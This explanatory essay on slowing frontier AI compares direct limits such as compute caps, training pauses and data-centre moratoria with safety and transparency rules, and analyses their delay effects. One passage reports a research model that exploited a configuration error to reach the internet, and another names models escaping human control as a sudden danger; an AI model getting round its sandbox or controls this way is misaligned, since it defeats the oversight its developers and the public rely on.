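# Slowing AI on purpose and slowing it as a side effect: direct limits on progress compared with safety and transparency rules

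## What it means to slow AI development

Slowing AI development means causing AI systems to reach a given level of capability later than they otherwise would. Nearly every proposal to do so concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do this work. People who want to slow it mostly want to give research on controlling these systems, and the laws that govern them, time to catch up with what the systems can do.

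Governments can slow AI development in two ways. They can limit the work directly, by capping the computing power used to build a model or by ordering a halt. They can also set safety and transparency rules, which may slow the work as a side effect because compliance takes money, staff and time. How much either kind of policy delays development depends on which parts of building a model take a company the most time.

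### How a frontier model comes about

A company starts with experiments, many of them small, to learn which ideas deserve a large training run. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages that follow. Developers collect and clean an immense number of examples, mostly from the internet. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This takes weeks or months and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. In post-training, engineers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, test the result, and repeat the process until the model meets their specification. Developers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface, web access and filters for harmful content. Finally, they deploy it to their own staff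 or to customers, and keep updating it. In practice the stages overlap, and developers often return to an earlier one.

The large training runs that get most of the attention account for a small part of research spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on compute (the processing power that trains, tests and runs AI models) for research and development. Only about $500 million of that went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and basic research, among other things. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They also measure spending rather than calculations performed. Chips tend to sit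 idle more during experiments, so the final runs' share of calculations is probably somewhat higher.

Still, a rule that stopped only the final runs would have affected roughly a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute that year. The rule would have a real effect, because every new model requires such a run. But researchers could keep working in the meantime, and they would probably start the next run with better methods than they had when the rule took effect.

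The pace of AI development depends on several inputs, including compute, algorithms, and the staff who choose the experiments and write the code. Companies are rapidly buying more compute. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Better training methods also get more capability out of the same chips. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains had come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and less from making models bigger.

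The newest input to AI development is AI itself. Companies use their own models for research, engineering, generating training data and evaluating other models, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's model Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". It also cites OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. As companies use AI more in this work, each model affects how quickly they can develop the next one.

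### Later release is not slower development

A company usually has a working model for some time before the public sees it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, collected several cases. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch in 2023. The gap has probably shortened since, though companies often don't disclose it. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, when it gave access to a small set of cybersecurity partners. At that point Anthropic did not plan to sell the model generally, because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws.

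If a law delays the release of a finished model by three months, the company's engineers can still use the model during that time to develop its successor, which may arrive on schedule. For this reason, the first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause that covers internal models as well as public ones. The paper is a set of proposals for "pacing", the word used since mid-2026 for deliberately moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed.

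Releasing a model also affects development. Customers bring in revenue that buys chips, and their feedback helps developers find faults. Rivals can study a public model or train their own on its outputs. The essay *How to think about slowing AI* lists deployment among the ways one lab's progress boosts the others. So a rule that delays release could slow a company's competitors more than it slows the company.

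Companies may stop releasing their best models. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 AI researchers gave a clear answer on this point. Half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. One thought companies would train a large model, hold it back, and sell cheaper models that had learned from it. Twenty interviews aren't enough to establish what companies will do. But if labs do keep these models to themselves, release dates will become a poor guide to the pace of development, and outsiders might think development had slowed when it hadn't.

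### Delay: a one-off shift or a lower rate

Delay has to refer to development, meaning how much later developers reach some capability level under a policy than they would have without it. Researchers can observe when developers reach that level under the policy, but can only estimate when they would have reached it otherwise. A company's own timetable is a weak substitute for that estimate, because timetables slip for many reasons.

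The length of a halt also differs from the delay it causes. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all. That makes the delay shorter than the halt. But Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. If they stay there, work on capabilities may also go more slowly after January, which would add to the delay.

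OpenAI's halt in the autumn of 2026 was shorter and in one respect broader. After a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, the company stopped both reinforcement learning (the reward-and-penalty part of training) and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A halt like this stops training and also deprives researchers of their AI assistants. Nobody has published an estimate of the delay either halt caused.

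The arithmetic is easier with an invented case. Say that developers, left alone, would reach some capability level in *T* months. A complete halt of *h* months moves the date to *T* + *h*, and it does the same for every later level. A cut in the rate of progress by a fraction *c* moves the date to *T* / (1 − *c*), so the delay is *cT* / (1 − *c*) and grows with the distance to the goal. Here is a three-month halt against a lasting 25% cut:

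| Months of progress needed at the normal pace | Months needed with a three-month halt | Months needed at a 25% lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 8 |
| 9 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 15 | 16 |
| 24 | 27 | 32 |
| 36 | 39 | 48 |

A three-month halt delays milestones less than nine months away by more than a one-quarter cut in the rate of progress does. For milestones further away, the cut causes more delay. A milestone that was 36 months away arrives a year late under the cut, compared with three months late after the halt. This larger delay depends on the cut staying in place. If the government lifts it after 12 months, developers will have made nine months of progress and will continue at full speed, so every later milestone arrives three months late, as it would after the halt.

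This reasoning holds even if progress is unsteady, but only if everything that drives progress stops or slows together, which real policies rarely achieve. If a halt covers training runs but chip deliveries continue, a company ends the halt with more compute than it had at the start and may then progress faster than before for a while, so *T* + *h* is an upper limit. *How to think about slowing AI* concludes from this that progress may partly return to its old trend after a temporary slowdown, so that powerful AI arrives somewhat later but the last stretch before it is shorter. The essay describes that last stretch as the most valuable time for safety research, though some commenters on the essay doubted that it would be much more productive than the time before it.

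### Two kinds of policy, and the letter of 2023

A *throttle* is a measure meant to slow AI development or stop it for a time. It limits either the pace of development or an input that determines that pace. A six-month halt to the largest training runs is a clear example.

By contrast, a duty to write and publish a safety policy, such as the one California's SB 53 now imposes on frontier developers, is a *guardrail*: a rule about what developers must disclose, test, report or secure that sets no limit on pace. Delaney and colleagues point out that the law requires a company to describe how it manages risk and to follow that description, but sets no minimum standard for the plan. A company that has published its policy and follows it may train as large a model as it can afford, as soon as it likes. Some time is still lost if the person who writes the policy would otherwise have been building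 the model. Delay that a rule causes but is not intended to cause is *side-effect delay*.

The best-known demand for a direct limit on AI progress is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they would not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, and its page now shows 31,810 signatures.

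The letter's demand was narrower than much of the reaction suggested. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, the Future of Life Institute said it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. It wanted to pause only the largest training runs, and it suggested using a run's compute as a proxy for how powerful the resulting model would be. Smaller experiments could have continued, so a six-month pause on these terms might well have delayed progress by less than six months. However, the letter also called for labs to shift their research towards making existing systems safer, which would have taken some people off the next model.

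The letter also asked for guardrails. Labs were to spend the six months agreeing on shared safety protocols, with outside audits, and policymakers were to set up regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, and liability for harm. The letter quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows, and added, "That point is now." It thus used support for limiting compute growth as a reason to pause, although such a limit lowers the rate of growth and a six-month pause is a one-time delay.

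The labs did not stop. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found the work "still charging ahead". Epoch AI's count, which runs to about mid-2025, lists 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 calculations to train. It puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 and Grok-3, from Musk's own company xAI, at 4.6 × 10^26, about 22 times as much. Many of the estimates are rough, but they put more than a dozen models above GPT-4, the letter's limit.

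By the end of the six months, the institute had turned to calling for regulation. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, told Axios that the British government's planned summit was now the best chance of "slowing down" AI. As proof that governments could do it, he pointed to China, where companies need approval before they offer products such as chatbots. That process can delay a release, but a company can keep training models while it waits for approval.

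## Two tests: what a measure is for and what it acts on

By definition, a throttle has both an aim, slowing AI, and a mechanism, a limit on pace or on an input. A guardrail normally has neither, but a measure can have only one. A governor worried about blackouts can refuse to connect new data centres to the grid, which limits compute, without wanting to slow AI. Someone who does want to slow AI can campaign for a reporting requirement because reports take time to write.

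Two tests distinguish a measure's aim from its mechanism. The first, the *test of aim*, is whether the measure's supporters would consider it a failure if everyone obeyed it and the pace of AI development stayed the same. If they would, slowing AI is one of its aims.

The *test of mechanism* concerns how the measure works. Suppose developers could comply instantly and for free. If development would still be slower, the measure limits the pace or an input. If it wouldn't, any delay in practice comes from the money, staff and time that compliance takes. Compliance here means only what the developer has to do. It excludes the months an official spends on a decision, because the developer can't remove them by working harder.

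### A compute cap, a disclosure duty and a conditional stop

A cap on training compute meets both tests when it is proposed in order to slow AI. Suppose a government caps training runs at 10^26 calculations when a company is planning a run of 10^27. The company can comply at no cost by cancelling the run, but it still won't have the model it wanted until its researchers learn to get the same capability from a tenth of the compute. If they already knew how and the model arrived on schedule, the cap's supporters would be disappointed. A cap of 10^30, however, would slow nobody for now, even if its supporters hoped it would.

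A disclosure duty meets neither test. If a company could write its SB 53 safety policy overnight and for free, the duty would not slow its engineers. Its supporters usually want outsiders to be able to see and judge the risks. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits of all frontier developers, argues in the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee. If auditors could examine the next model thoroughly without delaying its release, her argument would give her no reason to object.

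Disclosure can also slow development indirectly, even if compliance is free. When a developer discloses a fault, customers may go elsewhere and legislators may order a halt. These delays come from how people respond to the information, and the same information might help a rival go faster. The test of mechanism should therefore count only what the rule itself forbids or withholds.

A conditional stop, which halts work until a stated safety condition is met, is harder to classify, and the answer largely depends on who has to meet the condition. For example, a rule might forbid further training until a company has secured its model against theft. If the company complied instantly, it would secure the model and carry on training. The rule would cause no delay and its supporters would have what they wanted, so by both tests it resembles a guardrail. In practice, the company may not know how to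 meet the condition. Imagining instant compliance then leaves out the most important fact about the rule, that it could stop work for years.

Other stops end only when the government acts. One is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would bar developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning models that take at least 10^25 calculations to train until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Developers can do nothing to end the pause sooner, so it meets the test of mechanism. Sanders also left little doubt that the aim is to slow AI. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes him in its headline, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill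 could ban powerful AI in the US* quotes his view that a driver racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes".

### Intended delay and foreseen delay

Lawmakers usually know that a testing requirement will cost developers some time. If they pass it anyway, is the delay deliberate?

Philosophers have long argued over a more serious version of this question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the debate to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided he doesn't intend the death. An act can have two effects, only one of which is intended. In the usual modern example, one bomber pilot kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while another attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. Under the doctrine, the first pilot acts wrongly and the second may act permissibly, because only the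 first needs the deaths for his plan to work.

The doctrine deals with grave harms, whereas delaying an AI model harms some people and is a relief to others. Its distinction between means and side effects is still useful without the moral verdict. In one traditional formulation, the good effect must not come about through the bad one. For AI policy, we can likewise ask whether the safety comes about through the delay. When a developer tests a model and finds that it would help someone build a weapon, the safety comes from the discovery, and the two weeks the test took add nothing. With a six-month pause, the safety comes from what researchers and legislators do in that time. The delay is then a means to safety, so lawmakers intend it, even if they would rather have had the safety without it.

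On this reading, a delay that lawmakers foresee and accept, but don't rely on, is a side effect. They are still responsible for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling a harm a side effect doesn't excuse it. The benefit has to be in proportion to the harm, and the person should look for less harmful ways to get it. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people who cause such harm must accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to keep it small. Lawmakers' response to a faster test that is equally good at finding faults therefore suggests what they want, because those who want the delay have a reason to resist the test, while those who see delay as a drawback will welcome it.

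The distinction between intended and foreseen effects is hard to draw when the two effects are very closely connected. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. For example, a rule might forbid further training until a model passes a safety test. Regulators could claim that they intend only to prevent an unsafe model and merely foresee that some training will stop. But the rule prevents the unsafe model by stopping the training, so it is hard to see how they could intend one without the other. Philosophers have found no clear solution, which is a good reason to treat conditional stops like this one as a separate category.

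People are also more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, as research by Joshua Knobe showed. In the encyclopedia's example, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. If he does it to save five others, the death seems a foreseen side effect. If he does it to save a rare wildflower, many people may feel that he intended the death, although it plays the same part in both plans. Likewise, an executive who thinks that delay would be a disaster may see an ordinary reporting law as an attempt to slow AI, while a supporter sees the delay as only a regrettable side effect. The test of mechanism helps here because people can apply it without guessing at motives.

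### The four combinations

Combining the answers to both tests gives four kinds of measure:

| | Limits the pace or an input | Sets rules of conduct only |
|---|---|---|
| **Slowing AI is an aim** | A compute cap or a six-month training pause | A reporting or testing duty that people support because it obstructs |
| **Slowing AI is not an aim** | A pause on data-centre grid connections to protect the power supply | A duty to publish a safety policy so that outsiders can read it |

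The compute cap is a throttle by both tests, and the duty to publish for openness is an ordinary guardrail. The other two kinds are mixed. A reporting duty meant to obstruct AI development is written like a guardrail, and a pause to protect the grid can slow AI even if no official intends it to.

### Conduct rules as obstruction

In late 2022 Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, thought that people who feared catastrophe from AI had been too quick to dismiss the idea of slowing it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) responds to their reasons. She used "slowing down AI" broadly, to cover a general loss of speed (for example, because funding fell), a shift of people and money towards less dangerous projects, and a halt to a category of work until researchers were confident it was safe. She explicitly included both actions intended to slow progress and safety measures that slow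 it as a side effect.

Grace considered the objection that regulators don't understand advanced AI and would therefore write the wrong rules. She replied that this matters little to someone who only wants to slow a broad field, since "ignorant regulations do just fine at that every day (usually unintentionally)". She argued that there are many more ways for a thing to work badly than to work well, so a person needs to know much less about a car to break it than to make it run. She thought regulators' mistakes usually make many things go more slowly than people had hoped, while speeding up one particular thing might well take understanding. She made the same argument about public dislike, which has held back genetic engineering although few of its opponents could explain how it works.

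Grace's argument means that a person who wants AI to slow down has a reason to support conduct rules even if they do nothing for safety, though she didn't recommend writing bad rules on purpose. Someone who supports conduct rules for that reason has the same aim as someone who supports direct limits on progress.

Her evidence for the effect is uneven. The closest match is a survey she ran herself. She estimated that rules on research ethics and personal data accounted for perhaps more than half of the project's effort, though she allowed that she might have misunderstood the rules. Those are conduct rules that took up a researcher's time, but this is one person's rough estimate, and extra effort doesn't always mean a later finish. Her most striking example is the US Food and Drug Administration's ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that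 she says causes 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. The ban removed a step that every vaccine needs, so it is better evidence for the effect of direct limits than for that of reporting duties.

The argument also gives better grounds for thinking that poorly aimed efforts would slow AI on balance than for estimating by how much. Even the first conclusion was tentative, and Grace wasn't certain that anyone should try to slow AI soon. If the obstruction is random, some of it will hinder safety research, and some may hinder the wrong companies. Grace's list of objections includes the writer Scott Alexander's worry that criticism of AI progress mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful developers, so that reckless ones reach advanced AI first. A rule that only conscientious companies obey properly would have a similar effect.

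An obstructive guardrail has another weakness under the test of mechanism, which is that it causes delay only while compliance is slow or expensive. Compliance gets easier as companies hire staff for it, reuse last year's documents and have their own models draft new ones. A campaigner who wanted the delay for its own sake would then have to ask for more reports. A cap on compute doesn't have this weakness, because getting better at paperwork doesn't let a company use more compute.

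### Restrictions on inputs with other aims

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress to tighten the controls through the year-end defence bill. The push followed a scandal over the relationship between the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, is accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips.

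These controls limit an input, because a Chinese developer can't train a model on chips it can't buy, even if the seller completes the export paperwork quickly. Whether they aim to slow progress depends on whose progress is meant. Supporters want to keep powerful chips from Beijing, and most would probably consider the controls a failure if Chinese companies advanced just as fast without the chips. But most would be equally unhappy if American companies slowed down, since the point is to keep an advantage over China. The controls are therefore a partial throttle, aimed at one country's developers.

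The effect of chip export controls on frontier AI as a whole is less certain. As long as American companies lead, holding back their Chinese rivals doesn't by itself change when the leaders reach the next level of capability. Chips that can't go to China may go to American buyers, who would then progress faster. But a leader whose rivals are far behind might feel able to spend longer on safety. So a measure can severely restrict compute in one place and still cause little or no delay at the frontier.

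The Texas pause restricted a different input, electricity. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection through ERCOT, the operator of the state's main power grid, and barred these projects from moving forward until the audit was complete. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) gives local reasons for the order. ERCOT had requests for more than 474 gigawatts of power, over five times the state's record peak demand, and data centres accounted for about 90% of them. Abbott also wanted information on subsidies, water use, ownership and effects on neighbours. The document does not mention the pace of AI development. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order covered cloud storage and cryptocurrency mining as well as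 AI. Abbott would have had no reason to consider the audit a failure if AI had kept developing just as fast.

The order did limit an input, because chips need electricity and even a developer who answered every audit question on the first day had to wait for ERCOT. But the wait consisted almost entirely of review. If ERCOT could have checked all the projects overnight, it could have connected the ones that passed. In that respect, the Texas pause is closer to a slow permit process than to a fixed limit on how much power AI companies may use.

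The pause probably has little effect on frontier AI. It did not cover data centres under construction that already had approval, those that generate their own power, or those in parts of Texas outside the ERCOT grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Developers could also build in other states. Many of the requests were never likely to become data centres. In September, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT excluded 373 projects, totalling about 302 gigawatts, from its first group study. It conditionally placed 204 projects, totalling about 66 gigawatts, in the top tier.

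On 21 September Abbott also paused environmental permits for data centres. In October campaigners noticed that the state regulator was still approving some of them, and the regulator responded by shutting down its electronic filing system. It resumed normal reviews in mid-November. The grid pause apparently continued. According to the National Law Review article, there was no public sign as of 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it, and ERCOT's audit reports were due on 10 December.

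### The data-centre moratorium bill

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national freeze on data centres in March 2026, several months before the Texas order. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data centre. Its definition covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts with densely powered server racks or liquid cooling, whatever the site runs.

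The freeze would last until Congress passed laws that met certain conditions and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release and ensure that workers shared in the economic gains. They would also have to prevent new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills, worsening climate change or receiving subsidies, require them to create union jobs, and let local communities reject them. Developers can't pass laws, so even a willing company would have to wait. The bill therefore meets the test of mechanism. However, companies could go on training models in existing data centres, so the freeze would slow development mainly by stopping compute from growing.

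The bill has no clause that states its purpose. Its findings collect warnings about lost jobs, mass surveillance and human extinction, along with calls for a pause, including the open letter of 2023. But in Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the sponsors said it would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". So the bill, like a six-month pause, is meant to work through delay. On the sponsors' account, the moratorium is a throttle by both tests.

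But slowing AI can't be their only aim, because a data centre that has union jobs or pays for its own electricity trains models as quickly as one that doesn't. The bill also contains an ordinary guardrail, under which the Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre's water use, emissions, noise, wages and finances.

The bill's export section would ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, including allies. The sponsors wanted the ban to stop a global race to build dangerous AI, whereas supporters of the existing chip controls mostly want the United States to win such a race, or at least to stay ahead in it. Both groups would restrict the supply of chips, but they would judge the results by opposite standards.

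### Several authors and unstated purposes

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) contains the same freeze and findings as the Senate bill, but she presented it differently. Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) omits the sentence about slowing AI. It also refers to threats to "long-term economic and social stability" instead of "the future of humanity", the phrase used in the March announcement and still in the bill. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, had already described the purpose of the pause in terms of workers, consumers and the environment.

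Nine other House members cosponsored the bill. A member who signed because of electricity prices might consider it a success even if AI companies found all the compute they needed elsewhere, while one who signed because of extinction risk would not. The test of aim works for each supporter individually, but it gives no single result for a law that several people wrote and hundreds voted on. Counting supporters wouldn't settle it either, since many have more than one reason and may not know which they would give up first.

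These differences can affect what a law does. *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht's essay against pausing AI, appeared a week after the March announcement and treats the moratorium as a form of pause. Leicht lists the worries that unite its supporters, among them jobs, the environment, concentrated power and catastrophic risk. Nearly all of these have bigger lobbies than catastrophic risk does, so he expects safety advocates to lose when the coalition has to compromise. They might get the freeze without the export ban, or a law that hinders model releases but doesn't limit internal development. This is an opponent's prediction, and the House version kept the export ban, but no committee has yet bargained over the details. Leicht's argument is a reason for people who want a slowdown to ask what their allies want, even when they all support the same text.

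Unstated purposes are harder to assess. In autumn 2025 Abbott helped unveil a huge AI data centre in Abilene. Post-Register's *What’s happening around the state* reports that he praised the growth it would bring and considered the state's power supply more than sufficient. Less than a year later he stopped new grid connections. Webb (2026), in *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, called this a "striking reversal" by a governor up for re-election in November. Opposition to data centres had been growing across Texas all year, so Abbott may have wanted votes as well as a reliable grid. The two motives are compatible, and his order could not show how much each one counted.

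Abbott's later conduct doesn't make his motive clear. He lost the election on 3 November. Ten days later his office told the environmental regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and permits resumed before ERCOT had published its findings. He may never have wanted more delay than the audit needed, or he may have let permits resume because he no longer had an election to win.

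The winner, Gina Hinojosa, promised during the campaign to keep data-centre approvals paused until legislators pass new state laws (High Plains Public Radio, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). If she keeps that promise, developers will keep waiting for the same grid connections, but the wait will end with a vote in the legislature instead of an audit.

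## Measures that limit the pace directly

A direct limit on AI development has to apply to something an inspector can measure. The main proposals apply to the number of calculations in a single training run, the compute a company uses for research, the shares of compute that go to customers and to safety work, or the age of the models that help with research. Companies can still make progress in ways the rule doesn't cover, so the choice of what to measure largely determines how much delay a limit causes and how long it keeps working.

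### A ban on training runs above a threshold

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a ban on training runs that use more than a set number of calculations. To enforce it, governments would move every sizeable group of AI chips into data centres that inspectors monitor. Monitoring equipment would detect forbidden runs, and officials would track new chips from the factory to ensure they went only to approved sites. Countries would also check one another's compliance. Companies could keep running their existing models for customers.

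The ban applies to training because training a model is much easier to detect than using one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. Ordering a company to delete a forbidden model wouldn't help much. The leading open models take up about a terabyte, which is easy to copy, and nobody could prove to a rival country that every copy was gone.

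A ban on training runs above a compute limit stops developers from making models more capable by using more compute than the limit allows, but they can still look for better methods. According to Barnett, estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. If a government set the limit at 10^26 calculations, then after two years developers could get the same capability with a ninth of that compute at the low estimate, and with less than a three-thousandth at the high one. To keep models of that capability banned, the government would have to lower the limit by the same factor, and inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips.

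Distributed training, which spreads one run across many sites, causes a similar problem. Inspectors would like to ignore small data centres, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that small clusters may become useful for large runs when combined. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would produce. Smuggled chips and chips at secret military sites are harder to deal with, and a government that expects a ban may stockpile chips beforehand.

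Barnett thinks a ban lasting more than a few months would probably need restrictions on research as well. Officials could regularly interview researchers about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited them for a secret programme might attract attention. But interviews would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

### A cap or tax on research compute

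A ban on the largest runs leaves most research alone, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for limiting a company's total yearly compute for research and development. Small companies would be exempt. Above a certain level of use, a company would pay a tax that rises with each further unit, and a hard cap would apply at a higher level. A separate limit on individual training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one giant model.

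A government that caps research compute knows the most that companies will use, but not what the limit will cost them, whereas one that taxes it sets the price and has to guess how companies will respond. The essay favours caps for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a model that escapes human control, and taxes for harms that grow gradually. As better methods make research more valuable, companies will be willing to pay more tax to do more research. This relieves some of the pressure to expand research, but it also means the tax will slow research less unless the government raises it.

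An inspector could roughly estimate a company's research compute by subtracting the compute it uses to serve customers from the total it owns. A dishonest company would then label research as serving customers. It might also split into two companies, each with its own allowance. Some uses, such as generating artificial training data, are hard to classify even when everyone is honest. The essay proposes counting any compute that the company controls and whose results help its research, including failed runs. The separate limit on training runs is partly a precaution against false labels, because one enormous run would be harder to disguise than thousands of experiments.

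Foreign inspectors would find small experiments even harder to check. The methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) are meant for amounts of computation that take thousands of advanced chips several months, and don't necessarily work for smaller amounts. Limits on individual companies also hold back only the leaders, which lets other companies catch up.

The proposal depends on research slowing down when researchers have less compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute it took to develop 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. Where he could, he added up the calculations in each original paper's experiments, and he noted the capacity of the chips. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 calculations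 on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no calculations because they were more efficient ways to do the same mathematics, though researchers might still need many chips to test them.

Barnett then counted the innovations that would have been possible under various compute caps. About half could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model, GPT-2, and a similar share on hardware equal to eight H100s, a widely used AI chip. Both limits are far stricter than any proposed above. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

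The count leaves out failed experiments and many of the later tests that showed an innovation still worked in large models, so actual compute use was higher. It also leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. The compute used for each innovation has also been growing, by about 2.5 times a year among innovations that used a significant amount. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 calculations in 2028, and a cap near that level might slow research noticeably.

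A more basic problem is that Barnett's method shows whether researchers could have made a discovery under a cap, but not how soon. A company that now runs a thousand small experiments at once would have to run fewer under a tight cap, and would probably find out later which ideas work. Some ideas also work only in large models. The essay on slowing AI says that training models to reason wouldn't have worked at the scale of GPT-2, however many experiments researchers ran. Barnett's result is therefore stronger evidence against a cap that allows every experiment below a certain size than against a low limit on a company's total compute. Barnett warned against concluding that nobody can manage algorithmic progress, and suggested combining caps with legal restrictions.

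### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project would limit research compute indirectly, by requiring companies to use most of their compute for other purposes. In its example, a company must spend at least 70% of its compute on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The company keeps earning money, so this rule is easier to bear than one that leaves its data centres idle.

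The change would still be drastic. In one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). A company like that would have to raise the customer share from 27% or less to 70%. If the government set the share at 100%, the rule would amount to a pause, and any compute that customers didn't want would sit idle. Companies could still prepare by generating training data beforehand, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

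Auditors would work inside the companies with the same access as a privileged employee, and would have to watch for research disguised as customer service. For example, a friendly customer could use a company's model to produce training data and sell that data back to the company. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

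Safety research is harder to audit, because most research improves both safety and capability to some degree. The project would therefore require companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company that secretly used this compute for capabilities work would pay for all of it but share the benefit with every competitor. However, safety researchers might then avoid working on the company's best models, since publication could reveal how these are built. The project suggests starting with a 5% minimum, allowing some exceptions, and raising the share to 25% once the system seems to produce more safety than capability.

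In the project's own modelling, the floors take effect when AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone called the Automated Coder. The project assumed that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective research share is 10%. Most of the extra time came at relatively low levels of capability.

Gan's model, which uses several numbers from the AI Futures Project, helps to explain this. He writes the pace of progress as φ(*F*) × √(*xK*), where *K* is the company's total compute, *x* is the share used for capability research, and φ(*F*) is how productive research is when aided by a model of capability *F*. Because of the square root, halving the research share cuts the pace by only about 29%. In the model, total compute doubles every six months, and a company that uses half of it for capability research takes 18 months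 to get from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work.

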